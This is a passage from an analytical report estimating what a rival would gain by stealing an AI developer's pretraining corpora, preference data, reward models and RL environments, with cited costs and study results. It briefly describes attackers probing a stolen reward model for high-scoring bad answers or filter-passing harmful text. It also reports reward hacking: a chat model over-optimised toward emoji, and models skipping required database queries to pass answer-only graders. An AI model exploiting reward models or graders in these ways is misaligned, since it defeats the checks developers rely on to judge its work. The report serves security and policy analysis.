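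If a corpus was built from public sources, the method for building it is probably worth more to a rival than the corpus itself, because the rival can use the method to produce the corpus and can reuse it later. The corpus is worth more when the sources are private, since instructions for cleaning a newspaper archive, for example, are of little use to someone who doesn't have the archive.

### Text that a rival cannot crawl

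The Olmo 3 mix gives some idea of which kinds of text are scarce. The last column divides the tokens in the training mix by the tokens in the source pool, so a figure above 1 means the team repeated the material.

| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Mix (billion tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.6 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.8 |
| Papers from the arXiv repository | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
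| Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |

Ettinger and colleagues had more web pages than they wanted, but they repeated code about three times and mathematical pages more than four times. Chen and colleagues found a similar shortage. When they allowed less repetition, their method chose less text about software development and more literature. A few hundred billion tokens of good private code could therefore be more useful to a rival than several trillion tokens of web pages. The size of the advantage is uncertain because none of the experiments above included private code, purchased books or users' conversations.

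When a rival steals text from books and scanned documents, much of what it saves is labour. It could buy the same books, but it would then have to scan them and turn the images into text. Even without scanning, the processing can be extensive. Ettinger and colleagues collected 238 million PDFs, extracted the text with a specialised model, and removed duplicates, documents with sensitive personal information and poor-quality text, which left 108 million. An archive under an exclusive licence is different because the rival can't buy it, so stealing it could gain the rival up to the archive's full value to it.

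A stolen corpus could also help a rival train models for languages with little text online. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a model for Brazilian Portuguese, made roughly two passes through about 20 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Repeated text remains almost as useful as new text for up to about four passes, so 20 billion tokens can provide about 80 billion tokens of training. A stolen archive of 100 billion tokens would raise that to 480 billion. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that the best number of repetitions is higher for smaller archives and that an approximate figure is good enough, so a thief would not need the owner's exact settings.

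However, a model may need less text in each language than this suggests. In *ÜberWeb* (2026), DatologyAI describes a trillion-token training run in which the multilingual share rose from 5% to 20%. The multilingual text came to about 78 billion tokens for all its languages combined. The company, which has an interest in promoting its methods, reports broadly even performance across those languages. English text can help too. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, compares three public English corpora by how much each improved the models' Arabic.

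Specialist archives can be valuable even when they are small. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) cites 2020 research that found that further training on a modest amount of text from a field substantially improves a model's performance in that field, and that the improvement is larger when the text is less like ordinary web text. Medical records or engineering reports might be examples of such text.

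### Leading and trailing rivals

A leading laboratory already has good filters, enough computing power to search for a good mix of data, and private text of its own, so the web portion of a competitor's corpus would probably give it a modest improvement at best. A trailing rival can gain more relative to its size, but a modest improvement to a very large training run can still be worth more money. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory that spends $200 million on pretraining saves about $6 million if a stolen corpus makes the run 3% more efficient, while a small company that spends $3 million and becomes 30% more efficient saves less than $1 million.

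Most trailing developers can also get most of that improvement lawfully from public corpora and published recipes, or they can start from an open-weight model and not need a corpus. The developer most likely to gain a lot is one that can afford to pretrain but cannot crawl or buy the code, language data or specialist archive it lacks.

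## What would a rival gain from stolen preference data and reward models?

Preference data is less general than a pretraining corpus, because each record is a choice between answers that particular models wrote at a particular time. Its value to a rival depends on how useful those choices are for training the rival's own model, and on whether an AI judge could make equally good choices for less than a cent each.

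### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard formula for turning a reward model's scores, r, into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

To fit these probabilities to the recorded choices, training reduces the average of the following loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

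Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the three-line repair of the calendar program a score of 1.2 and the long rewrite a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the engineer prefers the short repair is σ(1), or about 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the engineer did choose the repair, and 1.31 if the engineer chose the rewrite. In the first case, training pushes the scores further apart. If they move to 1.5 and −0.1, the probability rises to 83% and the loss falls to 0.18.

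Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to both would change neither the probability nor the loss, so a single score means little by itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports that scores for different conversations often reflected length or style more than difficulty. A thief could use a stolen reward model to choose between two repairs, but could not tell from the scores alone whether either one works.

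### What there is to steal

Raw preference comparisons are expensive to collect but take up little storage. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 for weekly batches over six weeks. A single human judgement cost $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons for that model. At $1 to $10 each, a million comparisons would cost $1 million to $10 million, but at 10 kilobytes each they would take up only 10 gigabytes. Judgements can be cheaper when a company manages the raters itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with fewer than 20 annotators producing 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months.

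The instructions for raters fit in a short document. Developing them mainly takes staff time, including the first weeks of a contract, when the developer and the vendor work out what to ask for. They transfer well because they tell people how to judge answers from any model. They can also greatly improve the judgements. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of comparisons, then trained a reward model on each set. The reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on each task and a guideline for judging it, and by 3.2 points with the full procedure, which added search engines and AI assistants. A rival could also give stolen instructions to an AI judge, much as Anthropic's Constitutional AI method has a model choose between answers according to written principles.

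Expert-written answers can cost far more per record. At the $400 an hour that recruiters offered a civil rights attorney, an answer that takes two hours would cost $800. Ten thousand of them would cost $8 million and fill about 100 megabytes. These answers also transfer well between models. Fine-tuning on them involves no comparison with the model's own answers, so, as Lambert notes, it does not matter which model they were written for.

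Reward models are larger files. Liu and colleagues' models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, while Meta's preference models for its chat characters have 70 billion. At two bytes per weight, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes and 70 billion take up 140. Under the limit of 61 gigabytes a day considered earlier, the smaller file would take about six hours to leave the network and the larger one more than two days. Much of the cost of making a reward model comes from the comparisons used to train it.

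### Do one model's preferences help another?

*CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on preference pairs made from its own answers, and the model came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. Pairs made from the answers of another model, aya-3B, raised EuroLLM-9B's scores by at most 1.7 points and often left them flat or slightly lower. Aya-3B's answers were probably not the problem, because aya-3B came out ahead in 11 of 14 settings when trained on pairs made from them.

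Reward models can also be unreliable on answers from a model they weren't trained on. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on answers from several models, including GPT-4 and Llama. When tested on answers from the model it was meant to improve, it agreed with human judges 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of the reason is that a reward model gives each answer one score, but people's choices do not always fit a single ranking. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A gets the highest score if the data mostly pairs A with B and B with C, but C does if the data mostly pairs C with A and A with B. The best-fitting scores therefore depend on which answers appear in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives this dependence in general and concludes that developers have to retrain the reward model as the main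 model changes.

However, public preference datasets, which often pool answers from many models, can improve quite different models. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on each of five such datasets, using the same settings. The best dataset, TuluDPO, raised the Llama model's average score over 14 tests from 50.1 to 54.0 and the Qwen model's from 56.6 to 59.6. The other four also raised both averages, though in some cases by less than half a point.

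The evidence on finished reward models is also mixed. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a reward model often failed to help in reinforcement learning if it was built from a different starting model than the one being trained, even if it had a top score on their benchmark. They advise developers to "take the recipe" for a good reward model and build their own. But when Liu and colleagues used a reward model built on Llama to train Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen's average on four chat tests rose from 40.0 to 52.3, slightly above the official finished version (51.2). Their reward model scored 84.1 on the benchmark, against 72.8 for the one of the same size that Malik and colleagues trained, which may be why it transferred better. The two teams also used different tests.

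A thief can also avoid the problem by using the reward model for another purpose. It could have its own model write 16 answers to each question, keep the answer the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune on the answers it keeps. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and their success at picking the best of 16 answers. The thief could instead use the reward model to correct public preference data, then train its own reward model on the corrected pairs. Liu and colleagues used two reward models to check existing preference pairs, and reversed the recorded choice where the models' scores contradicted it. People agreed with 92% of the reversals in a sample.

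### How quickly do preferences go stale?

Whenever a batch of human comparisons arrived, Nie and colleagues trained a new reward model on all the batches so far. The table gives the percentage of choices in each batch that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Newest batch used in training | 23 Sept. 2024 batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
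| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model predicted 72.5% of the choices in its own batch, but only 57.2% of those in a batch dated 25 days later. Guessing would get 50%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank by about two thirds. On comparisons that raters made while chatting with the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, barely better than guessing. These figures come from a single product, where the conversations and features may have been changing along with the model.

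Old comparisons still have some use. The December reward model, trained on every batch, predicted the September choices at least as well as the September model had. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar policy at Meta. Over six rounds of post-training, the team trained reward models on all the available preference data but used only the latest batches to train the main model directly.

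A single theft would therefore give a rival a head start more than a lasting supply of useful data. If a stolen batch that would have cost $500,000 to collect keeps a third of its usefulness, the rival saves about $170,000 and part of the six weeks of collection, or less if the data fits its model poorly. The rival would then need its own raters or another theft. The newest batches may also be a poor fit for a rival with a weaker model. As Llama 2 improved, raters more often found the two answers almost equally good, and a model that still makes obvious mistakes has less to learn from such comparisons.

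### Can AI judges replace the raters?

AI preference labels are now so cheap that price is hardly an obstacle to collecting them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Lambert puts the price of an AI label in 2026 at under one cent, so a million comparisons would cost less than $10,000. The model providing the labels may even be a competitor's, such as Claude. Some labels need neither a human nor an AI judge. For example, when a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can mark the correct solution as preferred.

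Stealing human preference data would save a rival very little if AI judgements were just as good. Academic studies often find that the two perform comparably, but leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert. He describes human judgements as noisy but not very biased, and AI judgements as consistent but biased in ways that can affect the trained model. When Liu and colleagues filtered data for a reward model, filtering by AI judges alone raised the model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the AI-only process reached a score of about 74, while the process with human guidance reached 79, or 83 when it also reversed choices that looked wrong. AI judges have improved greatly since that study, so the gap has probably narrowed.

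AI has gone further in replacing people who write example answers. Lambert considers models better at this than most human writers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Developers still pay people to write new prompts, establish which answers are correct, and do tasks at the limit of what models can do. Expert judgements of this kind would be the hardest for a thief to replace. Companies also still pay for ordinary people's votes, at least for testing models. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026 after it began selling evaluations to companies.

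### Public preference data

Public datasets limit the gain further. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The table compares some of the results with those from 26 million pairs that the team selected from public sources and corrected. The last column shows scores on a test of how well the reward model predicts people's choices. This test is one of the seven in the average.

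| Training data | Who judged the answers | Average of seven tests (%) | Predicting human choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | AI | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| Arena votes (100,000) | People | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| All the public datasets together | Both | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| Curated by Liu and colleagues | Both | 85.8 | 77.3 |

Arena's human votes were the best uncurated data in the table for predicting human choices, but had the lowest average score. Combining all the datasets did not improve on the best single one, which averaged 69.4. Labelling errors may be one reason. When Djuhera and colleagues checked five public datasets with a separate reward model, its ranking differed from the recorded choice in 20–30% of the pairs in four of them.

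Careful selection made a much larger difference than volume. About 290,000 of the curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion weights to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that a budget of $50,000 could achieve this. Half would buy 50,000 human judgements at $0.50 each. The other half could buy, for example, 250,000 AI judgements at $0.05 each and 1.25 million automatic checks at $0.01 each. A rival can also download Liu and colleagues' finished reward models.

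Automatic methods can also improve on public data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generates new comparisons for the prompts in existing datasets, including the 272,000 in Tulu 3. Its comparisons worked better overall than the originals, but the original version of Skywork, a set of 80,000 prompts, was better for training reward models.

It is hard to know how much better the secret datasets are. Lambert knew of no open model whose developer had released all its human preference data and its collection methods. For general chat, though, a rival that can spend $50,000 would probably save little by stealing a reward model. It could save much more by stealing recent expert judgements in a field where public data is poor and AI judges are unreliable.

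### What rater instructions reveal

Rater instructions can also reveal the owner's plans to a rival. Lambert writes that such instructions are "normally never seen outside the lab". OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy.

Meta's work on its chat characters illustrates what such documents can contain. Nie and colleagues changed the questions for raters as they added features, such as image generation, and as they discovered faults. Throughout, they asked whether the model had refused a harmless request and whether it had used a stock phrase. They also collected extra comparisons because their reward model favoured English replies to people who wrote in Hindi. A competitor who saw this material at the time could have learned about a coming feature, a language Meta was working on and a weakness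 it had not yet fixed.

This information loses much of its value once the feature is public. Developers also publish some of their aims, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The secret instructions are more specific and include priorities and difficult cases that a general statement leaves out. Vendors also need copies, so a breach at a company such as Mercor could expose several developers' plans. Any personal details of the raters would add to the legal harm without making the data more useful for training.

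### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Even someone who never trains a model could use a stolen reward model to find bad answers that score well. For the calendar program, an attacker might generate 10,000 faulty repairs, score them all and keep the highest-scoring ones. If the reward model scores confident explanations too highly, the top result may be a confidently explained repair that still skips 29 February. With a private copy, the attacker can run as many searches as it likes without the owner noticing.

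Meta ran into such mistakes by accident. Reinforcement learning also searches for answers with high scores, and this search went too far in the twelfth version of Meta's chat model. A reward model trained on users' conversations preferred the new version's answers to the old one's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use rose sharply. In a test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, though this may have been due to chance. Nie and colleagues now try to keep a new version's win rate, as judged by reward models, below 65%.

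Many reward models are misled by an answer's style. On RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of good and bad answers, one open reward model with 70 billion parameters chose correctly 92.1% of the time in the easiest condition but only 54.0% in the hardest. The best standard model from Liu and colleagues fell only from 97.0% to 86.5%, so better data can reduce the problem.

Some of the reward model's weaknesses probably carry over to the owner's main model, because the owner trained the main model to score well on it. An attacker who knows these weaknesses has a better idea of where to look for faults in the public product. Some developers also use reward models to filter training data, and an attacker could write harmful text that passes the filter. But the attacker would still need a way to get that text into the data, and an owner that retrains its reward model every few weeks might fix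 the weakness first.

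## What would a rival gain from stolen RL environments and graders?

A rival that stole RL environments would avoid paying for the tasks in them, on which developers spend heavily. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a single year, according to a 2025 news report that Barber and Denain cite. The rival would still have to pay for the computing power to train on the tasks, which can cost more than the tasks did. It may also be able to get coding tasks cheaply and legally, because AI agents can now build them from public software.

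### What environments cost

The most detailed prices come from the interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | up to about $300,000 |
| Contract with a vendor | often six to seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

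OpenAI bought hundreds of simple website copies to train its ChatGPT Agent, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Three hundred such copies would cost $6 million.

Newer figures suggest that the market has grown but prices have stayed within this range. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that Halluminate, a start-up that sells financial environments, has annualised revenue in the "mid-eight figures", or roughly $50 million. Its customers include four of the five leading American developers of closed models. If those four provide most of the revenue, each pays about $3 million a quarter. In China, 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work. Buyers there have begun to test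 whether purchased data improves a model, and they blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be poor, so the price of a batch is an unreliable guide to its usefulness.

A rival with good managers might pay less than these prices by hiring experts directly. Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026 from all its data work, and about two thirds of its revenue goes to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). But the remaining third pays for work the rival would have to do itself. The people Barber and Denain interviewed found experts fairly easy to hire but much harder to manage and check.

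### What the price of exclusive rights shows

Suppose a batch of tasks costs $1 million on ordinary terms and $4.5 million with exclusive rights. A developer that buys exclusive rights pays an extra $3.5 million to keep the batch from everyone else. That premium is a rough market price for secrecy and one of the few measures of what secrecy is worth to an owner.

The premium for exclusive rights is a very imperfect measure of what a rival would gain from theft. A vendor that sells exclusively loses its sales to other customers, so with four or five likely customers, about the number of large American developers, it would ask for four or five times the price even if secrecy were worth little to any of them. The premium also buys protection from all rivals, whereas a theft usually helps only one, and part of the premium may pay for hiding the buyer's plans. The only evidence for the multiple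 is what two founders of environment companies have said.

The premium reflects what the owner could lose, not what a thief would gain. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments, so a rival can often buy something similar. Lawfare says that almost no law restricts American vendors from selling to Chinese developers, and argues that one should. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* repeats an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, though nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

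### What a thief still has to pay

Reinforcement learning requires many attempts at every task, and each attempt at a long task can take hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the cost by assuming 500,000 tokens per attempt, $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts at each task.

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task per training run

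Developers reuse tasks in later experiments and models. If a task is used in five runs, the computation costs $2,400, more than the price of most tasks.

The three work at Mechanize, which sells environments, and they use the calculation to argue that developers should pay more for each task because a poor task wastes expensive computation. The $15 was the public price of xAI's Grok 4 model, so it includes a profit margin that a thief with its own chips would not pay. The result also depends heavily on the length of the attempts. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, which Erdil and colleagues considered typical in August 2025, five runs would cost $480. They predicted that within about a year developers would spend a few thousand dollars per task and move away from automatically generated tasks. Most of the prices in the table above are lower, and some developers have since moved towards generated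 tasks.

Suppose a rival steals 5,000 tasks that cost their owner $1,000 each. The table uses Mechanize's assumptions to compare the rival's costs with the cost of buying equivalent tasks.

| Cost | Buying the tasks | Stealing the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tasks at $1,000 | $5 million | nothing |
| Five training runs at $480 per task | $12 million | $12 million |
| Total | $17 million | $12 million |

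The theft saves the rival 29% of the total cost. If the rival trains only once, it saves 68%, because the cost falls from $7.4 million to $2.4 million. The rival also avoids months of writing instructions for experts, checking their work and repairing faulty graders.

The rival must still get the tasks working on its own machines and run thousands of containers. This is less of an obstacle than it would seem from the largest systems. A rival that works on 32 tasks at a time, with 64 attempts at each, needs about 2,000 containers, while training DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model took millions of containers and similar sandboxes at once. DeepSeek fits more than 2,500 on one machine, though less efficient software might need several.

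Suppose the theft saves the rival $5 million and two months worth $1 million each, 60% of the tasks suit its model (f = 0.6), those tasks keep 80% of their usefulness (s = 0.8), and the rival has all the resources it needs (r = 1). If the information about the owner's plans is worth $500,000, the earlier formula gives a gain of 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 × $7 million + $0.5 million, or about $3.9 million. This estimate assumes that the rival would otherwise have bought tasks at full price.

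### How much do environments improve a model?

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that DeepSeek post-trained with standard algorithms, focusing its effort on generating data, tasks and environments. The company reports that improvements in their scale, diversity and verifiability "account for essentially all of the observed gains". The finished model performs about as well as leading closed models on several tests of computer work, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands.

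That is good evidence that a developer can make large gains without a new algorithm. It is weaker evidence about what a thief would gain, because DeepSeek also did more reinforcement learning, and the model's scores kept rising with the extra training. The report doesn't separate the effect of better environments from the effect of more training on them.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the tasks more directly in *CodeMidas*. The team, led from the Chinese company Xiaomi, generated 5,545 programming tasks from 3,185 open-source projects and trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on them. It repeated the training with random subsets of 1,000 and 3,000 tasks, and with about 8,000 tasks that it had not checked or filtered. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model solved on DeepSWE, an outside test of software repair, and on 200 CodeMidas tasks the team had set aside. The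 last row is calculated from the differences the team reports.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE (%) | CodeMidas test tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6 | 41.3 |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1 | 43.2 |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7 | 44.7 |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1 | 40.2 |

The first 1,000 tasks produced about 65% of the full improvement on both tests, so a thief who copied less than a fifth of the collection could get much of the benefit. Additional tasks also helped, although some of the differences are small. Training on 5,545 tasks instead of 3,000 gave the model nine more successes in 600 attempts (three at each of the 200 test tasks).

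The skills also carried over to other kinds of work. The share of programs that the model could rebuild almost completely from scratch rose from 4.5% to 21.5%, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. A stolen collection of coding tasks could therefore improve a rival's model in more than the skills those tasks test.

Vendors report similar improvements from expert-written tasks. According to EconoTimes, Mercor trained a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,928 such tasks, and its success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At $200 to $2,000 each, 1,928 tasks would cost about $400,000 to $3.9 million. Mercor has an interest in publishing a good result, but its figures resemble those of Ye and colleagues, who trained a different model. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from the vendor Surge did much to improve two Chinese models, Kimi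 K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they offer no measurements.

### Generating environments automatically

A rival's cheapest lawful alternative to stealing coding tasks may be to generate them from public code. SWE-rebench, an early automatic method, looks for recorded bug fixes that come with tests. According to Kourabi and Patel, it started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public repositories and produced 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5%.

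Ye and colleagues need no recorded bug. Applied to a calendar program that works correctly, their method would go roughly as follows:

1. An AI agent deletes the code that handles leap years and writes an instruction to restore the missing behaviour.
2. The agent runs the original program on inputs such as 28 February 2028, records the results and turns them into tests. It then removes any test that demands something the instruction doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of an error message.
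3. The system runs the tests in six fresh containers. Both runs on the incomplete program must fail, and all four on the original must pass.
4. Other agents search the container for leftover files that reveal the solution, and attempt the task several times. A reviewing agent checks whether the tests judged the attempts correctly. The system keeps the task only if some attempts succeed and others fail.

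DeepSeek uses a similar process, in which separate agents design a task, build its container, attempt it, inspect it and repair it. It also trains its models to construct better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

This checking uses computation, and neither company reports the cost per task. If building and testing one candidate takes as much computation as 20 attempts, which is a rough guess, Mechanize's figures imply a cost of $150 per candidate, or $300 per finished task if half the candidates fail. A cheaper model would reduce this considerably. At $300 per task, the thief in the earlier example would save $1.5 million instead of $5 million. If it also saved half a month instead of two, its gain would fall from $3.9 million to just under $1.5 million, a third of which would come from information about the owner's plans.

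Some of the value of stolen tasks comes from the filtering that has already removed weaker ones. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, 3,000 filtered tasks were more useful than 8,000 unfiltered ones on all three tests, but the unfiltered tasks still produced about 60% of the full improvement on DeepSWE. A thief that could otherwise generate only unfiltered tasks would gain the remaining 40% or so, and one with a good filter of its own would gain less.

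Automatic generation works less well where a task needs private information or expert judgement. DeepSeek builds some environments from its employees' and partners' work with its models, including records of failures. It recreates the tools and circumstances so that the next model can practise on what the last one got wrong. Anyone who stole these environments would learn the model's weaknesses and get tasks that a rival can't generate from public code. Private repositories are also valuable as a source of such tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire failed start-ups just for their code.

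Expert knowledge is harder still to generate. DeepSeek's model remains well behind the largest models on scientific tasks that require it. In August 2026, Halluminate released a test in which AI models investigate a company before an acquisition. One of the 88 tasks was to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, following the latest instructions as the terms changed. Professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks, and the best of seven leading models scored 51% on average. A model with that score would probably struggle to write reliable graders for this work.

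Checks for correctness don't guarantee that generated tasks are varied or realistic. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers have done much less work on measuring diversity, complexity and realism. A rival could generate 5,000 correct tasks that all train a model in much the same skills.

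### Public collections

A rival may be able to use public tasks and environments instead of generating its own. Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public collection that includes well-known tests, AI research tasks and textbook questions. SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks would cost about $21 million at $1,000 each, although few are likely to be worth that much to a leading developer. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the largest public host of code, to train its V3.2 model.

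Public tasks are most plentiful in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning on checkable tasks began. Public tasks for office work are harder to find, and their quality is uneven. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. A rival would therefore probably save the most by stealing a collection that covers a field such as finance or medicine, with tasks written by experts and simulated software that works properly.

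### When a task stops being useful

Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task. In the form DeepSeek uses, the training software subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. If 16 of 64 repairs to the calendar program pass, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt then counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 64 pass, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing. If p is the share of attempts that pass, the average size of these values is:

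p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This is highest, at 0.5, when half the attempts pass. It is 0.42 when 70% pass, 0.10 when 95% pass and 0.04 when 2% pass.

Developers try to avoid tasks that are too hard or too easy for the model. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that they want a task to have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and that they might discard it once the pass rate reaches about 70%. By the formula, a task at 70% still has 84% of the maximum value, so developers presumably drop it because harder tasks are a better use of their chips.

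A weaker rival could still learn a lot from these discarded tasks. If the owner's model passes a task 70% of the time and the rival's passes it 30% of the time, the formula gives 0.42 for both. The owner's newest tasks may be so hard that the rival's model never succeeds. An archive of retired tasks could therefore be worth more to a weaker rival than the current collection, even though the owner has little further use for it.

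Tasks quickly become less useful to a leading rival. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that the complexity of the company's environments has to double roughly every six to eight months for them to remain useful for training frontier models. If a task lost half its usefulness every seven months, it would keep about 74% after three months and 30% after a year. This is a crude interpretation of an estimate from someone who sells new environments, but it gives a starting value for s.

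Simulated software lasts longer. Kourabi and Patel note that developers pay for a website copy once and reuse it for later models, because they can keep writing harder tasks for it. Wu describes his company's intellectual property as its ability to keep increasing complexity "generation after generation". A thief who copies one generation of tasks doesn't gain that ability unless they also take the programs and instructions that produced the tasks.

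### Will the tasks work for the thief?

Environments have to work with the software that runs the model, gives it tools and records its actions. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic requires its vendors to follow particular technical frameworks in most fields. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai describes developers that have their own environments and ask vendors for containers that fit their specifications. A stolen task that calls one of the owner's internal services won't run until the thief replaces that service.

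Adapting a stolen environment to the thief's own training software is probably a minor obstacle if the tasks are in a common format such as Harbor's. DeepSeek trains its model with several competing programs for running coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and converts all the results to a single format. AI agents that can build an environment can presumably adapt one too. An environment that imitates a large office system has more connections to repair, but the thief can test whether the repairs work.

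A larger problem is that stolen tasks may be the wrong difficulty for the thief's model. For *HybridResearcher*, Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 21,000 tasks that require both a database query and a web search, and kept 700 for reinforcement learning. They discarded tasks that their model always or never solved, then removed ambiguous questions and duplicates and balanced the types of task. Their model had 4 billion weights, so a much larger one would probably find many of the 700 too easy. A thief with a much larger model would do better to take all 21,000 and repeat the selection, which requires more computation but no new tasks.

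A thief that cannot run reinforcement learning well may prefer the traces. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers are often more interested in fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. At the length Mechanize assumes, one successful trace for each of the 5,000 stolen tasks would total 2.5 billion tokens, or about 10 gigabytes. The thief could train on these directly instead of generating 64 attempts at every task, which would take 160 billion tokens. But its model would then learn to imitate the solutions the owner's model found instead of discovering better ones.

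### Graders and the software around them

The graders in a collection are often worth more than the simulated software. In coding, much of the software is free to download. For office work, suppose that a copy of a simple website costs $20,000 and supports 300 tasks at $1,000 each. The tasks then cost 15 times as much as the website, and most of that money presumably goes on writing and checking the graders, because the rest of a task is a short instruction. Anyone can also study the original website and copy it, but the hidden tests aren't available to study.

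Good graders are hard to make. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to cheating as the main sign of quality, and one founder said that it takes many rounds of revision. Problems also occur without deliberate cheating. Yoon and colleagues found that 79.5% of the attempts that had passed ordinary checks for a correct answer had never run a substantive database query, even though the questions were supposed to require one. The model had answered from memory, and a grader that checked only the final answer would have rewarded it for skipping the work. The team redesigned the questions to prevent such shortcuts, and it has an AI judge vote five times on each answer because a single vote was unreliable.

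Established tests have faulty graders too. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software tasks, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%. A rival that steals graders can't assume they are sound, but it can benefit from any corrections the owner has already made.

Graders based on tests transfer well between models. A test that checks whether a repaired calendar program shows 29 February is equally reliable whichever model wrote the repair, unlike a reward model. Rubrics fall between the two, because another company can read them but its own AI judge may apply them differently.

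The simulated software matters more when it is complex. If a copy of an office system costs $300,000 and supports the same 300 tasks, it costs as much as the tasks themselves. The graders may also depend on the software. For example, a test that checks whether the model filed an expense report correctly needs the system where the report should appear. A thief who took only the tests would have to rebuild that system, and a slight difference in how the rebuilt version stores dates or currencies could make a correct report fail.

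## Can a rival obtain the data without breaking in?

A rival may be able to get some of a developer's data from the finished model. If the developer has published the weights, the rival can run the model and look for training examples in its output. If the model is only available as an online service, the rival can collect its answers and train on them, although the developer's terms may forbid this. Both methods can reduce what the rival would gain by breaking in.

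### What a model memorises

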